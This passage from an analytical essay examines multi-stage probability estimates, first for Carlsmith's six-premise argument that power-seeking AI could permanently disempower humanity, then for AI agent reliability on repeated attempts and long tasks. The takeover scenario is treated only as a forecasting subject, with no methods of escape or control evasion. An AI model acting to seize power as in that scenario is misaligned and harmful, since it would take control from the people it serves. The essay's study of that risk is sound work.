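He also warned readers about the multiple-stage fallacy and added a three-premise version as a partial check. He gave these premises 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. But he had tried to keep all his estimates consistent, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the longer list didn't bias his result.

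### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nine of them gave a figure for every premise, and the table shows their answers, with the premises numbered as above.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
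| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
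| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% |
| Average of the nine | 62% | 67% | 52% | 58% | 53% | 84% | 5.6% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% |

Most reviewers' overall estimates are close to the product of their probabilities for the six premises. Daniel Kokotajlo's are an exception: his six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have distrusted the product. He may also have been counting catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises.

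The last row comes from superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The company Good Judgment collected their answers, and the figures are medians from May 2023. Their median for the overall risk was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the six premises.

### Averaging a panel's answers

A gap like this can arise even if every member of a panel multiplies correctly. Suppose one reviewer gives each of six premises a probability of 30% and another gives each 90%. Their products are 0.07% and 53.1%, which average 26.6%. But if the two reviewers' probabilities are averaged first, each premise gets 60%, and the product is only 4.7%.

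If each reviewer is equally likely to be right about all six premises, the correct probability that all six are true is 26.6%. As with Trump's stages, each premise that turns out to be true makes the next one more likely, because it is evidence for the reviewer who said 90%. The chance rises from 60% for the first premise to 90% for the sixth.

Multiplying the nine reviewers' average probabilities for the six premises gives 5.6%, while averaging each reviewer's own product gives 11.2%. Another reviewer, Nate Soares, also produced six probabilities, whose product is 69%. Including him raises the two results to 7.6% and 17%.

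The higher figures aren't necessarily better forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo account for almost three quarters of the 11.2%, so that figure depends heavily on giving them the same weight as everyone else. Averaging each premise separately would also be reasonable if people's accuracy on one premise were unrelated to their accuracy on another, for instance because one is about computing and the other about politics.

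Multiplying averages can also overstate the joint probability. If one reviewer gives two premises 90% and 30%, and another gives them 30% and 90%, both products are 27%, but multiplying the averages, 60% for each premise, gives 36%.

### Correlated answers

AronT, whose argument about dependence came up in the discussion of Silver's forecast, found that the reviewers' probabilities for different premises were mostly positively correlated. Reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others a high probability too.

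The nine complete sets of answers in the table show the same pattern. Twelve of the 15 pairs of premises have a positive correlation. The strongest correlation is 0.91, between the difficulty of building safe systems (premise 3) and the loss of human power (premise 5). It is still 0.86 without Thorstad's very low answers to both.

If each of the 15 correlations were independently as likely to be positive as negative, 12 or more would be positive 1.8% of the time. But all 15 come from the same nine people, so they are not independent. AronT made a similar calculation and warned readers to put almost no trust in it.

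A small sample also makes each correlation very uncertain. The correlation between premises 2 and 4 is 0.63, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. And the reviewers were not a random sample of experts, so even a precise figure might not apply to anyone else.

The correlation between reviewers' figures for different premises makes the product of the averages too low for someone who is unsure which reviewer to believe. It doesn't show that any reviewer multiplied wrongly, because a pessimist may give every premise a high figure and still condition each one properly on the earlier premises.

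### Replacing each estimate with a distribution

In 2022, Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that the usual estimates were too high because they ignored uncertainty. Bates, who had a background in health economics, entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. The contest's question assumed that AGI would be built, so Bates dropped Carlsmith's first premise and the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe.

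Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums and a blog where people discuss AI risk. Of these readers, 14 considered themselves experts to some degree. The simulation used the method that Sandberg and colleagues applied to published guesses about the Drake equation. In each of 5,000 runs, it drew one person's answer at random for each question and multiplied the answers.

About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The simple mean was 9.6%. Bates preferred the geometric mean of odds, which was 1.6%, and contrasted it with an estimate of 18.7% made from the same survey without accounting for uncertainty.

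(To find the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability.)

Bates explains the fall by saying that a high draw cannot make up for a low one. This is true of a single run. If four steps are at 60% and a fifth is at 10%, their product is 1.3%, and even a 100% chance at the sixth step can't raise it. But high and low draws balance out in the average over all runs. Suppose five steps are fixed at 60% and the sixth is equally likely to be 20% or 100%. The product is then either 1.6% or 7.8%, with a mean of 4.7%, the same as if the sixth step were also fixed at 60%.

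The table extends this to all six steps. Each one can be 30% or 90%, with equal chances.

| How the six steps vary | Mean of the product | Chance that the product is below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed at 60% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Each drawn independently | 4.7% | 66% |
| All high together or all low together | 26.6% | 50% |

With independent draws, the median falls to 2.0%, but the mean stays the same. Bates's simulation also drew its answers independently, so multiplying the simple average answer to each question would have given about the same 9.6% as the simulation. The fall from 9.6% to 1.6% comes entirely from choosing a different average. The 18.7% figure was probably higher than 9.6% because Bates summarised the survey answers with the geometric mean of odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100%.

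The Drake equation differs from Bates's model because it concerns a search, where shared uncertainty changes the answer even if the mean stays the same. Bates's model covers a single joint event, whose probability is the mean. Bates notes that the model assumes only one AGI is ever built. If there were several, the question would be whether at least one of them causes a catastrophe.

Drawing each answer independently also removes any correlation between one person's answers. One commenter objected that an optimist and a pessimist about AI usually differ on many steps at once. When Bates multiplied each person's own six answers, the simple mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Positively correlated answers would produce such an increase, though missing answers may explain some of it. Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlation,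 but thought the main conclusion would hold with the amount found in the survey.

### When a decision should use the mean

If a country is equally likely to face a 1% or a 50% risk of some disaster, the chance of the disaster is the mean, 25.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.1%, which would badly underprice an insurance policy. The mean is also the right figure for deciding whether to take a precaution that has a fixed cost and prevents the same share of disasters in either case.

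The choice of average mattered in the contest. The Future Fund's own estimate was 15%, and it considered a change major if the new estimate was below 7% or above 35%. The 1.6% is well below 7%, so it would count as a major change, while the 9.6% would not.

The full distribution becomes useful if people can learn more before they act. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion and a precaution that fully prevents it costs $10 billion. With a mean risk of 25.5%, the precaution is worth buying. But if a study could first reveal whether the risk is 1% or 50%, the country could skip the precaution in the low-risk case, saving $10 billion and accepting an expected loss of $1 billion. The low-risk case has an even chance of occurring, so the study is worth up to $4.5 billion.

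Bates draws a similar lesson and recommends more research into whether the risk is high or low, advice that doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure. The survey answers pointed in particular to the question of whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

### Soares's objection

Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He found it suspicious that Carlsmith's answer lay between these two figures.

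This is weak evidence of bias, since many carefully reasoned estimates would also lie between 1.6% and 12.5%. Soares found a clearer sign of the problem in his own figures. On the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. His quick estimates for the six premises gave 69%, even though he had expected the longer list to lower his answer and knew why it would.

Soares also argues that if the first few premises come true, some underlying cause is probably driving all of them, so the later ones should get very high probabilities. Carlsmith suggested some possible causes, including very rapid AI progress, general incompetence in society's response, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. But he saw no obvious physical link between how hard it is to make AI safe and when AI arrives or how well society responds. He thought any connection there would lie mostly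 in what the forecaster knows. Such a connection still affects the forecast, just as two tosses of the bent coin are connected for someone who doesn't know which way it is bent.

The fourth and fifth premises show how hard it can be to judge the direction of dependence. An AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage is dangerous, which makes a complete takeover more likely. Soares thinks few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. But a disaster on that scale might frighten governments into stopping AI development, which would make a takeover less likely. Soares expects governments to waste the warning, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents, and thought a vivid AI disaster could lead to research bans and close international cooperation.

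Carlsmith said he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, to reflect a closer link with the fourth. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his result to 10%.

Soares also objects that catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Carlsmith agreed that his product was a lower bound. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. He would have added one or two percentage points for such cases. In his reply to Soares, he doubted that they made up even half of the total risk, which would put the total at no more than about 10%.

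### A list of requirements for survival

Carlsmith had also turned his premises around, to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Humanity is safe from this particular scenario if any one of the six premises is false, so the result was about 95%. Soares objected that this keeps the same bias, because catastrophe still needs every step while survival needs only one. He proposed listing the requirements for survival instead:

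- at least 20 years to prepare
- a fairly easy technical problem
- a research community that takes the problem seriously and is competent

Someone trying to look uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to only a 22.5% chance of survival. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, also thought that focusing on how to avoid catastrophe, rather than on what success requires, made the risk look too low.

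Carlsmith replied that survival might not require all three. If humanity still had a 20% chance when at least one was missing, its overall chance would be 38%. The probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%, but Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the illustrative 22.5% for survival leave 72% unassigned. At least one list must therefore contain steps that aren't necessary. Writing both lists is a useful check, but it doesn't show how to divide the remaining 72%.

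Carlsmith also argued that some outcomes do require several unlikely things to happen. A forecast that somebody will win the lottery, then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, should get a tiny probability. He thought AI takeover involved at least two separate claims, and probably three: that advanced AI arrives, that making it safe is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for largely different reasons. In his view, a forecaster should divide the outcome into steps that are uncertain for different reasons, and make any important shared cause its own step.

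### Finding where people disagree

The best defence of the six premises is that they show where people disagree. Carlsmith wrote that he hoped to make debate more productive and cared less about the exact number. If he and the superforecasters had published only their overall estimates of 5% and 1%, readers might have concluded that the superforecasters were simply more sceptical about AI.

They gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that all three are true, twice his 21%. But their figures imply only a 0.5% chance that the last three are true if the first three are, compared with his 25%. The biggest disagreement is over the fifth premise, to which they gave 5% and he gave 40%. A debate about when advanced AI will arrive would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

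The superforecasters gave only 40% to the sixth premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regarded this as largely an ethical question and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. He changed his overall view only somewhat in response to their answers, partly because their written arguments had not moved him much and partly because their record on such long-term questions is less well established.

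This defence works even if the product is biased, because people can compare their answers to each premise without multiplying them. They do need to understand the premises in the same way, which was not always the case here. Soares, for example, said he had in mind a somewhat different class of dangerous AI systems than Carlsmith did, and some reviewers wanted clearer definitions of planning and strategic awareness.

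### Recent disputes

Researchers still argue about multi-step estimates of AI risk. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises a model from "AI Survival Stories", an article by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Grossi compares the model with the "Swiss cheese" models of accident research, in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only if a hazard gets through every layer.

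Grossi argues that if someone has no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it first seems. Positive dependence between the layers would have this effect, as it does for any joint event.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) objects more broadly that experts often rely on best guesses when they state a probability of AI catastrophe, because there is little empirical evidence. Lohn accepts that expert judgment may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use methods that express uncertainty without probabilities.

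Intervals are a simple way to do this. A forecaster might say only that each of six premises has a 50% to 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true. The product must then lie between 1.6% and 26%, however the premises depend on each other, because the conditional probabilities already account for that dependence. The forecaster doesn't have to say which values inside the range are more likely. But the range is only as reliable as the limits for each premise, and a forecaster who doesn't fully condition on the earlier premises may set them all too low.

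## AI systems on repeated attempts and long tasks

Nobody can yet check Carlsmith's estimates against the outcome, but researchers can run an AI system on the same task many times and count its successes. They can therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to test directly what Jensen's inequality implies for attempts that share a success rate.

Researchers use two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. If p is the chance of success at a particular task, and attempts at that task are independent, then

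pass@k = mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = mean of p^k,

where both means are over the tasks in the benchmark.

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, for an average of 50%. Over five independent attempts at each task, its pass@5 (at least one success) is 70% and its pass^5 (five successes) is 30%. Using the 50% average for every task would give 97% and 3%. At least one success is practically certain on the easy tasks and has a 41% chance on the hard ones, which averages to 70%. Five successes in a row have a 59% chance on the easy tasks and almost never happen on the hard ones, which averages to 30%.

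The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is 41 percentage points in this example. It would be 94 points if the system had a 50% chance of solving every task, and zero if it always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest.

### Twenty attempts at every task

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. In each task, the model talked to a simulated customer and edited a database, and a program checked whether the right records had changed and no others had. Each model tried every task 20 times, with the database reset before each attempt. The table compares some of the results with what the average success rate would predict.

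| Model | Average success | pass@20 from the average | pass@20 measured | pass^20 from the average | pass^20 reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | – | – | 0.03% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | over 99.99% | 93.89% | 0.0015% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | over 99.99% | 89.35% | 0.0002% | 10.93% |

Both errors are large and in the expected direction. Based on its average success rate, Kimi-K3 should fail 20 times in a row on about one task in 25 million, but it did so on 31 of the 507 tasks. The average is also a poor guide to how models compare on reliability. Claude Opus 5 is 9 points ahead of Kimi-K3 on a single attempt and 30 points ahead on pass^20.

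The reported pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because Li and colleagues raise each task's measured success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts counts as 0.95^20, or 36% of a success, although one attempt failed. For GPT-5.2 this method gives 11.75%, but the model succeeded all 20 times on only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%. The cause is again Jensen's inequality, since chance variation in the measured rates raises the mean of their 20th powers. Calculating the share of possible sets of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded avoids the problem. With c successes in n attempts, this share is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

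Other benchmarks show the same pattern. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 19.3% of single attempts succeed. If attempts were independent, five in a row would succeed 0.03% of the time, but the actual figure is 13.8%. Of the 24 tasks with at least one success, 12 succeeded every time.

METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar mix for GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and sometimes succeeds at the rest. If it has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the remaining tasks, its pass@5 is 66% and its pass^5 is 34%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which a system's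 attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

Some failures recur almost every time. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 systems never solved a task on all three attempts. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equals its pass@3, so it either solved a task on all three attempts or failed all three.

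*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this kind of consistency as separate from average success. *New Paper*, a summary of the study, reports that reliability improved only modestly over 18 months while accuracy improved substantially. The researchers ran each task five times, with the instructions reworded. Their definition of reliability also includes how well a system handles faulty tools and estimates its own chances of success.

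### Thousands of attempts at hard problems

In 2024 it was still common to judge a model by one attempt per problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models try the same problems up to thousands of times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% in a single attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. If every bug had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, five attempts would have fixed about 58%.

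This gain is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt worked, so Brown and colleagues stress areas such as programming and formal proofs, where a computer can check the answer.

They also found that the share of problems solved often follows a smooth curve over a 10,000-fold range in the number of attempts. The unsolved share fell as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by the same number. This was puzzling because the chance that a single problem stays unsolved should fall exponentially, which is much faster. If a problem has a 10% chance of being solved on each attempt, the chance that it is still unsolved is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after 100.

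*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to a large number of very hard problems. If a benchmark's problems have success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so it falls only from about 1% after 100 attempts to 0.1% after 1,000. The chance that a given problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the easy problems are solved first, so the ones that remain are increasingly hard. More generally, if the share of problems with a success chance below p is proportional to p^b when p is small, the unsolved share falls in proportion to 1/k^b.

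Schaeffer and colleagues found success rates with this kind of tail for the Pythia family of models on 128 mathematics problems and for leading AI systems on 159 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law.

Newer methods predict pass@k from a whole distribution of success rates. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The predicted pass@k is

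1 − b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

This is the chain rule, because each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails given that all the earlier ones failed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan et al., 2025) describes a version with an adjustable upper limit on the success rates.

The choice of distribution matters more as k grows. For the benchmark with chances of 90% and 10%, a beta distribution with the same mean and variance has a and b of about 0.28. It predicts a pass@5 of 68%, close to the true 70%, but a pass@100 of 86%, when the true figure is above 99.99%. The pass@100 prediction is too low because the beta distribution includes many tasks with almost no chance of success, and this benchmark has none. The two distributions are hard to tell apart from only a few attempts per task, because a task with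 a 1% chance and one with a 0.01% chance would both usually show no successes.

### Long tasks as chains of steps

A long task is a joint event if every step has to succeed. If a system makes a fatal error at each step with probability e, and the errors are independent, its chance of finishing n steps is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. On this argument, AI systems will fail at long enough tasks however good they are at single steps. But the same formula implies that a small drop in the error rate can greatly increase the length of task a system can finish. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% lets a system finish about 690 steps half the time, up from 69.

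METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50% on METR's fitted curve, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its 50% horizon T is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

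2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The result is the same whether an hour-long task is treated as one step or as six ten-minute steps.

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. METR found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. However, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons, while a constant failure rate implies a ratio of 3.1.

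Ord noticed a larger discrepancy for people. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's own figure is 6.25%, but that is the result for six hours.)

### The two horizons of Claude Opus 4.5

The half-life model did much worse on a later system. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

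Differences between tasks could produce this gap even if every task had a constant failure rate. Suppose the system has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks and ten hours on the other 70%. The table compares this mixture with a single half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes. The last column uses METR's formula, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Here β is 0.58, which makes the curve match both of METR's figures.

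| Task length | One half-life | Mixture of two | METR's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 36% | 40% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 13% | 28% |

A single half-life is therefore too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones. The hard 30% of tasks causes most of the failures on short tasks. On tasks of nearly five hours, the system has almost no chance at the hard kind, so nearly every success is on the easy kind. Beyond that length, the chance of success falls at about the easy kind's failure rate. Doubling the length reduces it to 36%, rather than the 25% that a single half-life predicts. Success in the first half of a task is evidence that the task is easy, just as Trump's early victories were evidence that his support was durable.

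Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with β of 1 or less is a mixture of constant failure rates. For such curves, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it is less than a tenth.

### How much of the gap is measurement error

The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is very uncertain. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gives the lower end of its 95% confidence interval as 1 hour 49 minutes, and the upper end is above 20 hours. At the lower end, a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the estimated 27 minutes.

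However, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a similar gap. On METR's larger set of tasks, its 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a ratio of about ten. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the two sets share 155 tasks.

In another note, METR (2026) examines how its statistical choices affect these figures. Its formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there make the fitted curve much flatter. A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio between them fell from ten to less than five. A mistake in METR's software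 also made every curve slightly too flat until METR corrected it in March 2026, after publishing the figures for Claude Opus 4.5.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the true length. For tasks that nobody has timed successfully, 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. When METR tried to remove the effect of this noise and used a formula that allows for occasional failures on easy tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizons became 7 hours 4 minutes and 1 hour 25 minutes, a ratio of five. That is still above 3.1, though METR warns against relying on such figures.

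Researchers also disagree about how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates each task's difficulty separately and distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon: the length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty, and the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task. Very hard tasks pull down the second figure, just as very low values can pull a mean far below the median. For what is probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gives about 110 minutes for the typical task and five for the random one, while METR's figure on the newer tasks is 42 minutes.

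Moss first argued that METR's method measures performance on a typical task and so overstates what systems can do. METR researchers replied that it comes closer to measuring performance on a randomly chosen task, because they fit their curve to the results of all tasks of a given length, including the hard ones. They also suspected that Moss's model treats errors in the human completion times as differences in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model that treats guessed times separately, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

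The data give almost no guidance on time horizons at higher reliability. The curve in the table would put Claude Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about seven seconds, while assuming a single half-life gives four minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks. In May 2026 it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

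### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

The flat curves could come from a system becoming less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, rather than from a mixture of tasks. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during a task if κ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people, and suggested that people are better at correcting their errors.

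In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because of this analysis. With κ at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes than the 93 minutes predicted by a constant rate. Ord was still puzzled that the model's κ was no lower than that of other AI systems, since a lower value would have explained the remaining gap.

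But a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates also gives a κ below 1, so the curve alone cannot show that the rate falls within a task. Zhao proposes using repeated attempts to separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant failure rate, the chance that two attempts at it both succeed equals the chance of succeeding once at an equally hard task twice as long. In the mixture above, the chance that two attempts at a task of 4 hours 49 minutes both succeed is 36%, the same as the chance of one success at 9 hours 38 minutes. If the failure rate fell during a task, one success at the longer task would be more likely than two at the shorter one, and if the rate rose, it would be less likely.

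Zhao found no model in METR's data whose failure rate clearly fell. When Zhao compared attempts made at different times, the rate appeared to rise for all five leading models in the older data set and for three of five in the newer one. But when Zhao used all pairs of attempts and only tasks that people had timed, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise.

Even the older result may have another explanation. Difficulty for an AI system may grow faster than the time a person needs, so a two-hour task could be more than twice as risky as a one-hour task even if the failure rate stays constant during each task. Zhao's method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which researchers cannot confirm from METR's data. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. The work is a single-author preprint.

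*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment, with 10,664 attempts at several kinds of task at different lengths. A constant failure rate per step fitted best of three possible curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models often stayed almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly, which a constant rate cannot produce. The kind of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model did, so the simple chain may work for one kind of task and still fail for a mixed set such as METR's.

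### Errors that cause errors, and repairs

An AI system usually works from a record of its own earlier steps, so one mistake can lead to others. This can make the simple calculation too high or too low, depending on how the forecaster measures the error rate.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and a 20% chance at each step after that. Over 100 steps, it errs on 8% of steps on average. Raising 92% to the 100th power gives a 0.02% chance of a perfect run, but the true chance is 37%. The 8% average is misleading here because most of the errors occur after the first mistake. By the chain rule, the chance of a perfect run depends on the error rate at each step given that all earlier steps succeeded, which is 1%.

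The opposite mistake is to measure the error rate on short tasks and apply it to long ones. If the chance of error rises steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the hundredth, because the system has more material to keep track of, the chance of completing all 100 steps without error is 13%. Using 1% throughout gives 37%.

Multiplying per-step success rates underestimates the chance of completing a task when a system can fix its own errors. A system that makes an error at 1% of steps has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, its chance of finishing rises to 90%. Kwa and colleagues compared transcripts of failed runs by an older and a newer model, and saw that the newer one was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked.

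A long task with retries combines both kinds of question, because every step must succeed but each step needs only one successful try. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a 90% success rate. With one try per step, the chance of finishing is 0.5%. If the system can check its work and has three independent tries at each step, the chance is 95%. But if 10% of steps are beyond the system, more tries at them don't help, and the chance stays at 0.5%. The recurring failures in *DMAIC-Bench* suggest that some real tasks contain such steps.

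A system must also notice that something is wrong before it can try again. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally, after the model had made valid changes to the database. Neither the model's final message nor its list of actions reliably showed that the task had failed.
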